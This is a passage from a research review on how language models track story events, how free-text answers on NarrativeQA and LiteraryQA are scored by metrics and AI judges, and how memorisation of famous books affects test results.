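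If the story says that Bob can see what Carla does, the model also has to connect her action with his knowledge. Prakash and colleagues copied the activations for the sentence about Bob seeing Carla into a story in which he could not see her. The model's answer changed from "unknown" to the name of Carla's drink, so the model was using the sentence to determine what Bob knows.

Each experiment used 80 stories that the model had answered correctly, so the account explains how the model succeeds but not how often. Bob also lacks information about Carla's container, whereas Sally is mistaken about the marble. Prakash and colleagues report the same mechanism on BigToM, a separate set of belief stories, but all of these stories are very short. A novel may have dozens of characters, each with several names, who learn things from letters, gossip and lies, and a system of order numbers may not be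 enough to track them.

### Updating while reading or waiting for the question

BART and T5 process their input in both directions, so the activations for a beaker's first description can already reflect what happens to it later. Most current language models process text from left to right, so their activations for that description can't reflect later events. They could update their information about every box after each sentence, or they could gather the relevant information only once they reach the question.

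In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found evidence that models work out what is in a box only when asked about it. They used the boxes test, mainly with CodeLlama 13B, and probed the activations at the last token of an unfinished sentence such as "Box 1 contains the". Probes trained to predict which box each object was in were right less than 30% of the time for objects in the text (chance is about 12%). Probes trained to predict only whether an object was in the box in question were right nearly 90% of the time (chance is about 50%). At that point, the activations contained information about the contents of the relevant box but little about the others.

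Tang and colleagues also found that the model handles removal crudely. When the text says that an object was removed from a box, the activations for the object's name contain a signal that makes the object less likely to appear in an answer about any box. This works in the boxes test because there is only one object of each kind. Tang and colleagues predicted that this method would fail in three other situations. The table shows how often two models wrongly left out an object because of an earlier removal.

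| Situation | CodeLlama 13B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| The text removes a hat from Box 0, but the hat is in Box 3. The question is about Box 3. | 84% | 49% |
| Boxes 0 and 3 each contain a pill. The text removes the one in Box 0, and the question is about Box 3. | 56% | 27% |
| The text removes a peach from Box 1 and then puts it in Box 0. The question is about Box 0. | 62% | 1% |

Erasing the mark from the activations restored the missing object in 59% to 74% of the failures in the first two situations, so the mark did cause many of those failures. The first situation is an odd test because its instruction makes no sense, and a person might hesitate too. The second is common in fiction, where two characters may each own a ring and one of them loses it.

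The third situation requires the model to account for the order of events, which the larger model nearly always did. The sentences follow the order in which things happen, so the result doesn't show how a model handles a story told out of order, such as a novel with flashbacks. The larger model also did better in the other two situations, and newer models may do better still.

### Contradictions that the model does not report

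Information can be present in a model's activations and still not affect its output. *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian* (De Langis, Öncel and colleagues, 2025) tested six Llama and Qwen models, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, on 25 pairs of short stories, most of them from a psychological study of reading. The two stories in a pair are almost identical, but one contains a contradiction, such as Mary being a vegetarian and later ordering a cheeseburger.

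All the models gave the critical sentence a lower probability when it contradicted the story. At the end of that sentence, a simple probe could tell the contradictory stories from the others with about 80% accuracy. By the end of the story, the probe's accuracy was much lower, and close to chance for the smaller models. Either the information had faded or it remained at the earlier sentence, where the model could still retrieve it.

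De Langis and colleagues asked the models to rate each story's coherence from 1 to 7, and the ratings barely reflected the contradictions. Qwen2.5 7B gave the coherent stories an average of 6.63 and the contradictory ones 6.61. Llama 3.1 70B separated them best, with averages of 6.47 and 4.61. Asking for a true-or-false judgment of coherence instead didn't help, and the two models that reasoned before answering still had trouble.

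The 80% is a rough figure because it comes from only 25 pairs. The ratings are also open to interpretation, since a vegetarian can have a lapse and a reader might still call the story coherent. It is harder to explain in this way why the models were more sensitive to events that don't fit a setting, such as old jeans at a formal restaurant, than to behaviour that contradicts a character's traits. Human readers show no such difference. General knowledge is enough to notice that the jeans are out of place, but a reader has to learn from the story that Mary is a vegetarian.

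### Disabling the parts that respond to stories

Liu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models*, searched GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B for parts that respond to stories in general. They used short passages rated for how story-like they are and looked for parts that were more active on the story-like ones. They had the clearest results with features, which are patterns that a second network extracts from a model's activations. They then disabled these features and measured how much worse the models predicted the next token.

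When the researchers disabled the story features, prediction error rose more on passages that were more story-like. The correlation was between 0.83 and 0.86 in the three models, and close to zero when the researchers disabled the same number of random features instead. The features also affected writing. Three of the researchers compared 90 pairs of stories by Llama, one written with the story features and one without, and didn't know which was which. In 78 pairs, they found the story written without the features less story-like.

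The effect on tests was less clear. The figures below show how many points more accuracy changed than when random features were disabled.

| Test | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Story Cloze, English | −9.1 | −6.4 |
| Story Cloze, Russian | −7.6 | −0.7 |
| Story Cloze, Chinese | −5.0 | +0.2 |
| Story Cloze, Hindi | −5.3 | −1.2 |
| CosmosQA (questions about personal blog stories) | −2.8 | −1.6 |
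| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | +2.6 | −0.3 |

Both models lost accuracy on the English stories but not on the science questions, as expected if the features help with stories. However, Llama lost almost nothing in the other languages, and three tests of false or unsupported statements gave mixed results. Story Cloze is also a doubtful measure, because a classifier once chose most of the right endings from their style alone. Disabling the features may have stopped the models from using such cues without affecting how well they follow a plot. Many of the features respond to punctuation and the ends of sentences, which may help a model recognise a story but not understand it.

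### Do models encode events that have not happened yet?

*Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested for something like a reader's sense of what may come next in a story. It studied four newer models with 24 to 32 billion parameters, including OLMo 3.1 32B and Gemma 4 31B. Each model wrote 500 stories. GPT-6 Sol, another language model, picked out 23,355 main events from the stories and noted whether each one changed a character's mind, a relationship between characters or the world around them. In a sample of these events, most of the human judges agreed with 91.9% of its choices.

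At the end of each event, a probe predicted the types of later events from the model's activations. In all four models, it predicted at least the next four events better than a guess based on how common each event type was. The story so far makes some events more likely than others, so the probe could do this even if the models hadn't planned those events. Jung and colleagues therefore trained other predictors on the text alone, using a separate network to turn the text into numbers. The probes did significantly better than these predictors only for the next event. For OLMo, the probe scored 0.70 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.61 for the better text-only predictor and 0.47 for the guess.

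They also tried to change the stories by adding a pattern from the probe to the models' activations throughout the writing. In OLMo, adding it strongly raised the share of events that change relationships by 17 percentage points, and adding the reverse pattern lowered it by 24 points. Adding the pattern even more strongly had larger effects but made some stories repetitive or left them without any events. In Gemma, whose activations had given the most accurate predictions of the four models, adding the pattern in either direction lowered the share, and much of the text broke down.

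The four models were writing their own stories, so the activations may partly reflect what a model was about to write. A model reading a novel has no control over the plot, and the experiment doesn't show whether it anticipates events in the same way.

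## How are free answers marked, and can the marks be trusted?

Saha and colleagues compare two DuoRC answers, "using his wife's gun" and "with Dana's handgun", which can mean the same thing but share no words. If one is the reference answer and a system gives the other, its answer gets an F1 score of 0.

Marking this pair correctly requires knowing that a handgun is a gun and that Dana is the wife. The second fact comes only from the plot, which F1 and ROUGE-L don't use. *Evaluating Question Answering Evaluation* (Chen, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2019) gives a similar example from NarrativeQA. Asked who comes to pick up a package, a system answered "two men", while the reference answer was "drug dealers". In the summary, the two men are drug dealers. People gave the answer 5 out of 5, but its ROUGE-L score was 0.

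Wrong answers can also score well. In a test on causes and effects, a system answered "tip A" when the reference answer was "tip B", and earned an F1 of 0.66. This is probably because scorers conventionally ignore articles. Without the "a", the system's answer is just "tip", which has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5.

### Longer answers score lower

F1 and ROUGE-L fall when a system writes more than the reference answer, even if everything it writes is true. *L-Eval* tested several models from 2023 on NarrativeQA questions. Claude-100k had an F1 of 10.4, below the 12.2 of ChatGLM2-32k, a small open model, but Claude's answers were on average 127 words longer than the reference answers. When GPT-4 compared each model's answers with those of a third model, Claude's win rate was 69% and ChatGLM2's was 35%.

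*L-Eval* then told the models how many words the reference answer had. Claude's F1 rose to 19.1, ahead of ChatGLM2's 14.0. Claude's win rate fell to 58%, so GPT-4 may have favored longer answers, or the shorter answers may have left out something useful.

In *ZeroSCROLLS*, Shaham, Ivgi and colleagues (2023) report a NarrativeQA F1 of 32.6 for Claude and 27.6 for GPT-4. They often found that GPT-4's answers were correct but in the wrong form, such as a full sentence where the instructions asked for a phrase. The five-point gap may therefore reflect how closely each model followed the instructions.

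### METEOR

METEOR, which Banerjee and Lavie designed in 2005 for marking machine translations, corrects some of these faults. It matches two words if they are identical, have the same stem or are synonyms, so "pistol" can match "handgun". It also gives recall more weight than precision. In the original version:

METEOR = (1 − penalty) × 10 × P × R ÷ (R + 9 × P)

penalty = 0.5 × (runs ÷ matched words)³

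Here "runs" is the number of unbroken stretches that the matched words form in the same order in both texts. For the answer "Oscar is her son" and the reference "her son", P is 0.5 and R is 1, so the second part of the formula gives 0.91. The two matched words form one run, which makes the penalty 0.06 and the score 0.85. F1 was 0.67, so METEOR deducts less than half as much as F1 for the two extra words.

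METEOR still compares only the two answers. It also gives "two men" 0, because the words are not synonyms of "drug dealers", and it handles very long answers badly. *MOCHA* (Chen, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2020) quotes a question about a feature of two doors, to which the reference answer is "soundproofed". A system answered with a full sentence saying that the doors were heavily soundproofed, and why. People gave this answer 5 out of 5, but it scored only 0.17 on METEOR and 0.15 on ROUGE-L.

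### The audit of NarrativeQA

A correct answer can also lose marks because the question or the reference answer is faulty. Bonomo and colleagues looked for such faults in NarrativeQA's test questions when they made LiteraryQA. They set aside the 178 films, which account for about half the questions, and sorted the 177 books by hand. Eight books were paired with the summary of a different work, 20 were plays and 11 were not narratives.

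Only the eight wrong summaries are errors, since Bonomo and colleagues removed the plays to make the collection more uniform. The errors matter only in the full-story setting, where 320 questions were about a story the system never received. In the summary setting, the questions still match the summaries.

This left 138 books with 4,223 questions, which Bonomo and colleagues cleaned as follows:

1. They downloaded the books again and removed licence notices, web-page code and other text that wasn't part of the story, about 3,000 tokens per book.
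2. They removed 125 questions that nearly repeated another question about the same book. ROUGE-L found the candidates, and people confirmed them.
3. They gave a language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, each question with the book's summary. The model had to say whether the question was grammatical and answerable from the summary and, if not, rewrite it with as few changes as possible.
4. The model did the same for each reference answer, checking that it was correct, complete and to the point.
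5. They dropped the 308 items in which the model had changed both the question and an answer, and then five more duplicates.

The model altered 1,608 of the 4,223 items (38%), and the cleaned set has 3,785 items. Some changes corrected serious faults. One question asks how a woman named Zuleika chooses to leave Oxford, and the model replaced one of its reference answers, "All of the undergraduate students," with "She orders a special train to Cambridge." Other changes were unnecessary. For a question about who an orphan went to live with, the model expanded "Aunt and uncle" into a full sentence with their names.

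The 38% therefore overstates how much of NarrativeQA was faulty. Two of the researchers independently checked 583 items from 20 books, spending about 30 hours each. Their table, whose caption is ambiguous, appears to show that they accepted 80% to 85% of the original questions and 75% to 87% of the original reference answers. Their average agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), is 0.71 in the table but 0.83 in the text.

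The two researchers also checked the 176 items in this sample that the model had changed. They judged at least 95% of the corrections good when the model had changed only the question or only the answers, but 65% when it had changed both, so they dropped all the items with changes to both.

Using a language model to clean the data may have introduced a bias. Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model used, had a ROUGE-L of 21.7 on the unedited questions about the 138 books and 25.3 on the final set, while Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite's score rose only from 22.9 to 23.0. Bonomo and colleagues attribute the improvement to cleaner data, but cleaner data should have helped both models. Some of the new reference answers are probably worded the way Haiku would word them. The audit also used the summaries as its standard, so it couldn't catch mistakes in them.

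### Comparing the marking methods with people

Bonomo and colleagues next tested which marking methods agree with human judgement. They drew 500 questions from NarrativeQA and 500 from LiteraryQA and had seven language models answer them all from the full text, producing 7,000 answers. Two of the researchers marked every answer from 1 (completely wrong) to 5 (the same as a reference answer, or a paraphrase of it). They marked each once using only the reference answers and once using the book's summary as well.

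For each marking method, Bonomo and colleagues ranked the seven systems by their average score and compared the ranking with the human one, using Kendall's tau (τ). To calculate τ, one takes every pair of systems and checks whether both rankings put the same system ahead. If they agree on C pairs and disagree on D pairs:

τ = (C − D) ÷ (C + D)

Identical rankings give 1, opposite rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give about 0. Seven systems make 21 pairs.

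The scores on LiteraryQA are an example. The judge in the last column is Prometheus 2, a small open language model trained to mark answers. It scored a sample of the answers from 1 to 5.

| System | ROUGE-L | METEOR | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| NExtLong 8B | 41.6 | 36.2 | 2.836 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.0 | 36.7 | 2.981 |
| GLM-4 9B | 33.7 | 38.5 | 3.149 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 33.0 | 36.3 | 3.123 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 31.2 | 33.1 | 2.843 |
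| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 25.3 | 29.9 | 3.296 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 23.0 | 28.3 | 2.860 |

Claude 3.5 Haiku is sixth of seven on ROUGE-L and first according to the judge, while NExtLong is first on ROUGE-L and last according to the judge. The two rankings agree on the order of 8 of the 21 pairs and disagree on 13. Kendall's τ is therefore −5/21, or −0.24.

The next table shows how well each method's ranking agreed with the human ranking, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. It compares a judge that received the summary with people who also had it.

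| Marking method | What it received | τ on NarrativeQA | τ on LiteraryQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | Reference answers | 0.03 (−0.48 to 0.42) | 0.06 (−0.24 to 0.39) |
| METEOR | Reference answers | 0.15 (−0.33 to 0.62) | 0.44 (0.14 to 0.81) |
| Prometheus 2 | Reference answers | 0.22 (−0.24 to 0.68) | 0.45 (−0.05 to 0.88) |
| Prometheus 2 | Reference answers and summary | 0.32 (−0.05 to 0.68) | 0.69 (0.33 to 0.98) |
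| GPT-4.1 | Reference answers | 0.35 (−0.10 to 0.81) | 0.33 (−0.14 to 0.71) |
| GPT-4.1 | Reference answers and summary | 0.51 (0.09 to 0.90) | 0.56 (0.20 to 0.90) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Reference answers | 0.31 (−0.14 to 0.78) | 0.37 (−0.14 to 0.81) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Reference answers and summary | 0.58 (0.20 to 0.90) | 0.52 (0.09 to 0.90) |

A τ of 0.69 means that the judge and the people put about 18 of the 21 pairs in the same order. A τ of 0.03 means agreement on about 11, roughly what chance would give. F1 did no better than ROUGE-L.

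The intervals are wide because there are few systems. Reversing the order of a single pair changes a method's τ by almost 0.1. The data can't show which judge is best, or that the judges beat METEOR on LiteraryQA. The difference between ROUGE-L and Prometheus 2 with the summary is better supported, since their intervals on LiteraryQA barely overlap.

Judges that did not see the summary were not clearly better than METEOR. On LiteraryQA, METEOR had a higher τ than GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and about the same τ as Prometheus 2. Access to the story therefore seems to matter at least as much as using a language model. For example, a judge that has the summary can accept "two men" in place of "drug dealers".

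### Why word sharing once worked

In 2019, Chen and colleagues (a different group from the one that studied the CNN/Daily Mail test) found that scores based on shared words agreed reasonably well with human marks on NarrativeQA. They took 500 answers that a neural network had given from the summaries, leaving out any that matched the reference exactly, and two of the researchers marked them from 1 to 5. The correlation (τ) with these marks was 0.61 for METEOR and 0.58 for ROUGE-L.

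Chen and colleagues ranked 500 answers by one system, while Bonomo and colleagues ranked seven systems by their averages. Suppose one system answers in two words and is right six times out of ten, while another writes full sentences and is right nine times out of ten. The first system's right answers each get an F1 of 1, the second's each get 0.4, and all wrong answers get 0. F1 separates right from wrong answers perfectly within each system, yet the first system averages 0.6 and the second 0.36. A score can thus rank one system's answers well and still be unreliable for comparing systems that write differently.

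The older system's answers were also easier to mark by the words they shared with the reference answers, because the system could copy from the same summary that the reference writers had read. Modern models read the whole book and phrase answers in their own way.

Chen and colleagues expected scores based on shared words to work less well as answers became freer. They turned a multiple-choice test on everyday situations into one with free answers, many of which had no words in common with the text. On that test, τ fell to 0.54 for METEOR and 0.49 for ROUGE-L. *Semantic Answer Similarity for Evaluating Question Answering Models* (2021) reports that both scores agree only very weakly with people's judgments when two answers share no words.

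*MOCHA* warned that a marking method can look strong on the answers of weak systems and fail once systems improve. It used its 40,000 human marks to train LERC, a neural network that reads the passage and the question as well as the two answers. On NarrativeQA, LERC's correlation with human marks was 0.74, compared with 0.62 for METEOR and 0.50 for ROUGE-L. Chen and colleagues also wrote 200 pairs of similar answers, one better than the other, such as "Taylor appreciates Kendall" and "Kendall appreciates Taylor". LERC gave the better one a higher score 80% of the time. That is still a lot of mistakes on pairs like these, but the older methods did at least 14 percentage points worse.

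### What can go wrong with a language-model judge

Judges have become common in tests on long texts. *HELMET* (2024), a collection of such tests, uses one to mark summaries and answers to questions on long documents. When GPT-4o received more of the text, the judge's score for its summaries rose, while ROUGE-L varied by no more than two points. *Narrative Knowledge Weaver* (2026) uses DeepSeek-V4 to mark answers about film scripts and fairy tales.

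A model acting as judge may ignore the reference answer when it conflicts with the answer the model would otherwise give. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, took questions from four tests of general and scientific knowledge and replaced the reference answers with wrong ones. They told thirteen judges to mark by the reference, so an answer that matched the wrong reference should have passed. On science questions, with replacements drawn at random from the same test, GPT-4o's accuracy as a judge fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, no better than chance. GPT-5's fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. Stricter instructions reduced GPT-4o's drop from 49 points to 34, and asking it to reason step by step increased the drop to 66.

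Nobody would normally give a judge such absurd references, and the questions were not about stories. But fiction often contradicts general knowledge, and a judge may remember a famous novel. Memory could improve the marking, since a judge that knew how Zuleika left Oxford would rightly disregard the reference about the undergraduates. But nobody could tell from the score whether the judge had used the reference or its memory.

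Lee and colleagues list other known biases. Judges tend to favour answers that are long, are well formatted or express no uncertainty, and answers written by themselves or related models. *L-Eval* tells its judge not to count details as an advantage if they are missing from the reference answer.

That remedy has a drawback for questions about whole books, because an answer based on a close reading of the book could lose marks for true details that the reference answer and the summary omit. Under the marking scheme of Bonomo and colleagues, a correct answer gets 4 instead of 5 if it contains minor details that the marker can't verify, and 3 if it adds major information that the marker can't verify.

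Bonomo and colleagues also mention cost and lack of transparency. Anyone can recalculate a ROUGE-L score years later, but a commercial model used as a judge may change or become unavailable.

### Evidence from 2026 on judging stories

Recent studies of judges and stories mostly concern story quality rather than the correctness of answers. *Spoiler Alert* (2026) had a judge and several people make yes-or-no judgements about story endings. The judge agreed with the human majority 68.3% of the time, with a kappa of 0.36. It was more lenient than people, accepting 88 endings that they had rejected and rejecting 46 that they had accepted. But the kappa among the people themselves was only 0.40, so a better judge could hardly have scored much higher.

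In *Retell, Reward, Repeat* (2026), a study of story retellings, Gemini 3 Flash's ratings had an average correlation of 0.44 with the median of three people's ratings, compared with 0.25 and 0.30 for two smaller AI judges. On average, one person's ratings had a correlation of 0.40 with the other two people's. In *NARRA-Gym for Evaluating Interactive Narrative Agents* (2026), AI judges and people agreed on which models were best at interactive stories but agreed less about those in the middle. Liu and colleagues report in their survey that AI judges give consistent ratings when the prompt changes but fail to justify them with sound reasoning.

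Marking an answer against a reference is a more definite task than rating a story's quality. The two people who marked the NarrativeQA and LiteraryQA answers agreed at a τ of about 0.8. The low figures for story quality are therefore a poor guide to how well judges mark answers, but they still suggest more caution with questions about theme or motive, where people disagree.

### NarrativeQA scores from 2017 to 2024

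The faults in the data lowered scores only a little. Claude 3.5 Haiku's ROUGE-L was 4.6 points higher on the cleaned set than on the original questions for all 177 books, and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite's was 1.0 point higher. Haiku's gain may be inflated. The human score on NarrativeQA's summaries is 57, so faulty items explain only a small part of why these models score in the twenties. The audit didn't cover the films, whose questions could have more or fewer faults.

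Answer style has a larger effect. Telling Claude-100k how long its answers should be raised its F1 by almost nine points, a bigger difference than that between many of the systems researchers have compared. The effect of style favours systems trained on NarrativeQA, such as CoLT5, which *ZeroSCROLLS* listed at 31.0 in 2023, above GPT-4's 27.6. GPT-4 could also read only 8,192 tokens of each story, half as many as CoLT5.

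Comparisons among the span-copying systems of 2017 to 2019 are safer, because their answers were similar in style and Chen and colleagues' evidence applies to systems much like them. Large differences between one system's scores are also safer to interpret, such as the gap between summaries and full stories for Frermann's system, which copied spans in both settings.

METEOR is one of NarrativeQA's official scores, so many older papers report it next to ROUGE-L. It is better than ROUGE-L for comparing systems, but not reliable enough to decide between systems with similar scores. Its τ on the original NarrativeQA was only 0.15, and on LiteraryQA it also ranked Claude 3.5 Haiku sixth. To compare a 2021 system fairly with a current one, researchers would need the older system's answers and would have to mark both sets with the same judge.

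## Are models reading the book or remembering it?

A model can answer a question correctly by reading the story or by remembering it, and its score doesn't show which. NarrativeQA's books come from Project Gutenberg and DuoRC's plots come from Wikipedia and IMDb, all freely available online. Current language models learn from huge collections of text, much of it from the web, so they have probably seen many of these books and plots, along with study guides and reviews of the famous ones. NarrativeQA's questions and reference answers are public too, so models may also have seen those. The networks of 2017 had little of this advantage, because the stories they trained on were not the ones in the test.

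Memory especially weakens tests whose questions are written from one text and answered from another. NarrativeQA's questions were written from plot summaries, so a model that remembers the summary can match the question against it.

### Filling in a missing name

In *Speak, Memory*, Chang, Soni and colleagues (2023) tested which books ChatGPT and GPT-4 knew. They took 100 passages of 40 to 60 tokens from each of 571 works of fiction published between 1749 and 2020. Each passage contained only one name, a character's, which they replaced with a gap for the model to fill. In a passage from Chinua Achebe's *Things Fall Apart*, a man and his family go to the farm with seed yams, hoes and machetes after heavy rain. GPT-4 correctly answered "Okonkwo", although nothing in the passage points to that name. One of the researchers scored 0% on the test without outside help, and always answering "Mary",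 the most common name, would score 0.6%.

GPT-4 scored 98% on *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, 76% on the first Harry Potter book and 70% on *Emma*. It averaged 24.4% on novels published before 1923 and 23.5% on science fiction and fantasy, but only 3.3% on bestsellers and 1.7% on novels by Black authors. For books from before 1928, the scores correlated at 0.74 with the number of Google results for phrases from the book. Memorization therefore tends to be strongest for the widely copied classics that NarrativeQA relies on. GPT-4 scored 49% on *The Call of the Wild*, one of LiteraryQA's test books.

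Chang and colleagues also tested whether having memorized a book helps GPT-4 with other tasks. They gave it 250-word passages and compared the tenth of the books it had memorized best with the tenth it had memorized least. Its estimates of the year of publication were off by an average of 0.6 years for the first group and 14.5 years for the second. Its estimates of how much time passes in a passage had correlations with people's estimates of 0.50 and 0.27 respectively, but this difference was not statistically significant, and it nearly disappeared when they compared fifths instead of tenths (0.47 and 0.46).

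Memory clearly helped GPT-4 with a fact about the book, which it could recall once it recognised the passage, but may not have helped with a question that requires working something out from the passage. Many questions in story tests, such as who killed whom, are closer to factual recall, because a study guide may state the answer.

The missing-name test can exaggerate how much a model remembers. Srivastava, Korukluoglu and colleagues (2025), in *OWL*, point out that names like Alice occur in a large share of the test's passages. A model that recognises Wonderland can answer "Alice" every time without remembering the sentence. For their own test of 20 English-language books, they balanced the names and asked models to identify the book and its author from a passage. On average, the models identified 63.8% of the English passages and 47.2% of the passages from published Spanish, Turkish and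 Vietnamese translations.

They then machine-translated the passages into six languages, including Yoruba and Tahitian, in which they could find no published translations of the books. GPT-4o, the strongest of their models, still identified the book and author 69.4% of the time but filled in only 6.3% of the missing names. Character names that survive translation may explain part of the 69.4%. Even so, a test designer can't hide a famous book by rewording it. The low score on missing names indicates that a model can recognise a book without being able to recall its details.

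### The dispute over memorised text

Other researchers measure memory by how much of a book's exact wording a model can reproduce, though in 2026 they disagreed about what counts as evidence. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reports that training three models further on one author's novels made them reproduce large parts of other books. The share of Gillian Flynn's *Gone Girl* that they reproduced rose from 6.2% to about 35%, and for some books the share reached 85–90%.

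The method divides a book into excerpts, usually of 300 to 500 words, and has GPT-4o summarise each one. The model under test then writes 100 passages from each summary in the author's style. Any five or more consecutive words that also appear anywhere in the book count as reproduced, unless they repeat the summary.

Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, argues that this measure is invalid. Researchers normally require a match of about 37 words, because shorter ones can arise by chance. Cooper's example is the phrase "two cups on the table", which any fluent writer might produce. The method also generates about 100 times as much text as the book contains, which makes chance matches more likely. The summaries may also leak the book's wording, and the paper Cooper criticizes has no control experiment to show how many matches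 would occur without memorization.

Cooper accepts that models memorise books, and that the unbroken matches of hundreds of words reported in the same paper are genuine. Cooper and colleagues had earlier got Llama 3.1 70B to reproduce nearly the whole first Harry Potter book.

*StoryScope* (2026) compared stories written by five recent models with human-written ones. As a control, it counted only overlaps beyond those it found after shuffling the human stories. Depending on the model, between 0.4% and 1.2% of the stories shared a run of 13 words with their human counterpart. The strongest cases were mostly classics, such as *The Legend of Sleepy Hollow* and *Heart of Darkness*.

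Exact wording is the wrong thing to measure for story-reading tests, whichever threshold is right, because a model trained on reviews of *Gone Girl* can give the ending without being able to reproduce a sentence of the book. Cooper also distinguishes memorisation, what a model has stored, from extraction, getting the model to reproduce it. A model may have stored text that nobody has managed to extract, so a low figure for reproduced text doesn't establish that a book is safe to use in a test.

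### Taking the book away

A closed-book test gives the model the reading test's own questions without the text, so it measures more directly how well the model can answer without reading. *NovelQA* (Wang, Ning and colleagues, 2024) did this with 2,305 questions about 89 novels. The table shows the percentage of correct answers with and without the novel.

| Model | Multiple choice, no book | Multiple choice, with book | Free answer, no book | Free answer, with book |
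|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 60.9 | 71.8 | 34.3 | 46.9 |
| Claude 2.1 | 51.8 | 66.8 | 22.4 | 46.0 |
| InternLM2 20B | 33.1 | 49.2 | 15.5 | 32.4 |
| InternLM2 7B | 33.6 | 43.5 | 14.1 | 30.9 |

When given the novel, GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 had almost the same score on free answers. But the text added 23.7 points to Claude's closed-book score and only 12.6 to GPT-4's, so models with nearly equal scores can have very different amounts of prior knowledge. Part of the difference may come from the length of the books, which average more than 200,000 tokens. Wang and colleagues cut off the end of any novel that exceeded a model's limit, which was 128,000 tokens for GPT-4 and 200,000 for Claude. For questions about the missing chapters, GPT-4 had to rely on memory or guess even in the "with book" condition.

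Questions also differ in how easily a model can answer them from memory. Wang and colleagues suggest that models are more likely to have learned what films, fan fiction and reviews repeat about a novel than the details these leave out. NovelQA has many questions about such details, including how often a phrase occurs. Questions written from plot summaries, as in NarrativeQA and LiteraryQA, are probably easier to answer from memory, because a summary contains what other accounts of the book repeat.

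Bonomo and colleagues tested models on LiteraryQA with only the title, with the whole book and with the summary. They found the task easiest with the summary and say that having only the title limited the models' performance. On NarrativeQA's full-story task, Qwen3-8B without the text scored no higher than BART had in 2021 from the question alone, so its score needn't reflect any memory of the stories.

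### When the closed-book score is zero

Pham, Chang and Iyyer (2025), in *CLIPPER*, used language models to write claims about public-domain novels. The claims come in pairs, one true and one false, and a model gets credit only if it judges both correctly, so random guessing earns 25%. Three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters scored 0.0% given only the book's title and author, and between 32.8% and 51.4% given the text. Pham and colleagues conclude that any memorisation of the books did not affect the models' performance on the task.

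The gap shows that the text was needed, but a score of 0.0% is suspicious. Random guessing would get about a quarter of the pairs right, while calling every claim false would get none right, because each pair contains a true claim. The zeros may therefore reflect models giving every claim the same verdict when there is no book. When Pham and colleagues withheld the title and author as well, two of the same models scored 20.2% and 21.7%. Adding the title is unlikely to reduce what a model can recall about a book, so the score must depend partly on how the model responds to the prompt. A model with some knowledge of the book could still score zero by giving every claim the same verdict.

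Refusals can also hide a model's knowledge. *From Crawled to Published* (2025), a study of question answering with web documents, ran its closed-book test with two different instructions. One told the model to reply "Not enough context" if the information was missing, and the other told it to answer from its own knowledge. The paper warns that the first understates the model's knowledge, since a model may have information but decline to give it. A closed-book test should therefore ask for a best guess.

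### What follows from a closed-book score

A model that can answer a question without the book may still read the answer in the text when it has it. GPT-4 scored 34.3% on NovelQA without the books and 46.9% with them, but this doesn't mean that about three quarters of the higher score came from memory. *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2026) proposes testing models on the same questions under four conditions: no evidence, the full text, retrieved excerpts, and only the relevant evidence. This would identify the questions that a model can answer only with the text, which provide the best evidence of reading.

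Memory may have helped even on those questions. A model may not recall a scene from the question alone but still recognise it in the text. Familiarity with a text can also make it easier to follow without supplying the answer.

In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) used the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles to test the effect of familiarity. They wrote twelve questions per article, then made ten fictitious versions of each article by replacing its people, places, dates and numbers with invented ones, while keeping the reasoning needed for each question the same. On reasoning questions whose answers changed with the replacements, all nine models did worse on the fictitious versions. The largest drop on any type of question was 15.7 points.

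If the models had been reciting remembered facts, their wrong answers would often have matched the real article. They rarely did, so recalling the answer doesn't explain most of the errors. Invented names may be harder to keep apart, or a model may reason better about things it has read about often. The articles are not stories, but the same could apply to novels. A model might fail every closed-book question about *Emma* and still find the plot easier to follow because it already knows who the characters are.

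### Disguising, altering or replacing the story

The simplest remedy is to change the characters' names, as ∞Bench, a collection of tests on long texts, does with published novels. Karpinska, Thai and colleagues (2024), in *One Thousand and One Pairs*, gave GPT-4 Turbo excerpts from these altered novels, and it recognised the original books and identified the changed names. They checked only one model, but the result isn't surprising, since the plot, setting and style remained.

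Changing the plot is a stronger check, because the same question then has different answers in the original and altered stories. A model that gives the original answer to a question about the altered story is relying on memory. Altering a novel is difficult because its events depend on one another. If somebody else fires the fatal shot, the trial, the confession and the widow's revenge have to change too, or the altered story will contain a plot hole. Tighidet and colleagues had to write rules to keep even short articles consistent. For example, the numbers of dead and injured must still add up to the number of casualties. The work took about two hours per article, even though an AI system had drafted the questions and rules. A typical novel is more than a hundred times as long.

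Another option is to test models on books published after their training, as NoCha does. This only works temporarily, because later models may train on those books or on reviews of them. Recent books are also under copyright, so researchers can't share them freely. Karpinska and colleagues keep most of NoCha private, partly to stop developers from training on it, and plan to add newer books.

Some researchers use newly written stories instead. In *RECON* (2026), a program works out the facts of an invented investigation, including conflicting sources and findings that later turn out to be invalid, and a language model only puts them into words. No model can have read these case files before, but they are built around particular kinds of inference, and following one may be quite different from following a novel.

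*ANIMASK* (2026), a study of how models play characters in simulated story worlds, screened each of its stories for memory with five tests:

1. The model reads the first 300 words and has to identify the work.
2. It fills in a missing name in a 50-word passage.
3. It reads 60 words and has to continue with the exact words that follow.
4. It predicts the ending from the title and a description of the setup.
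5. It says what it knows about the story from the title, author and place of publication.

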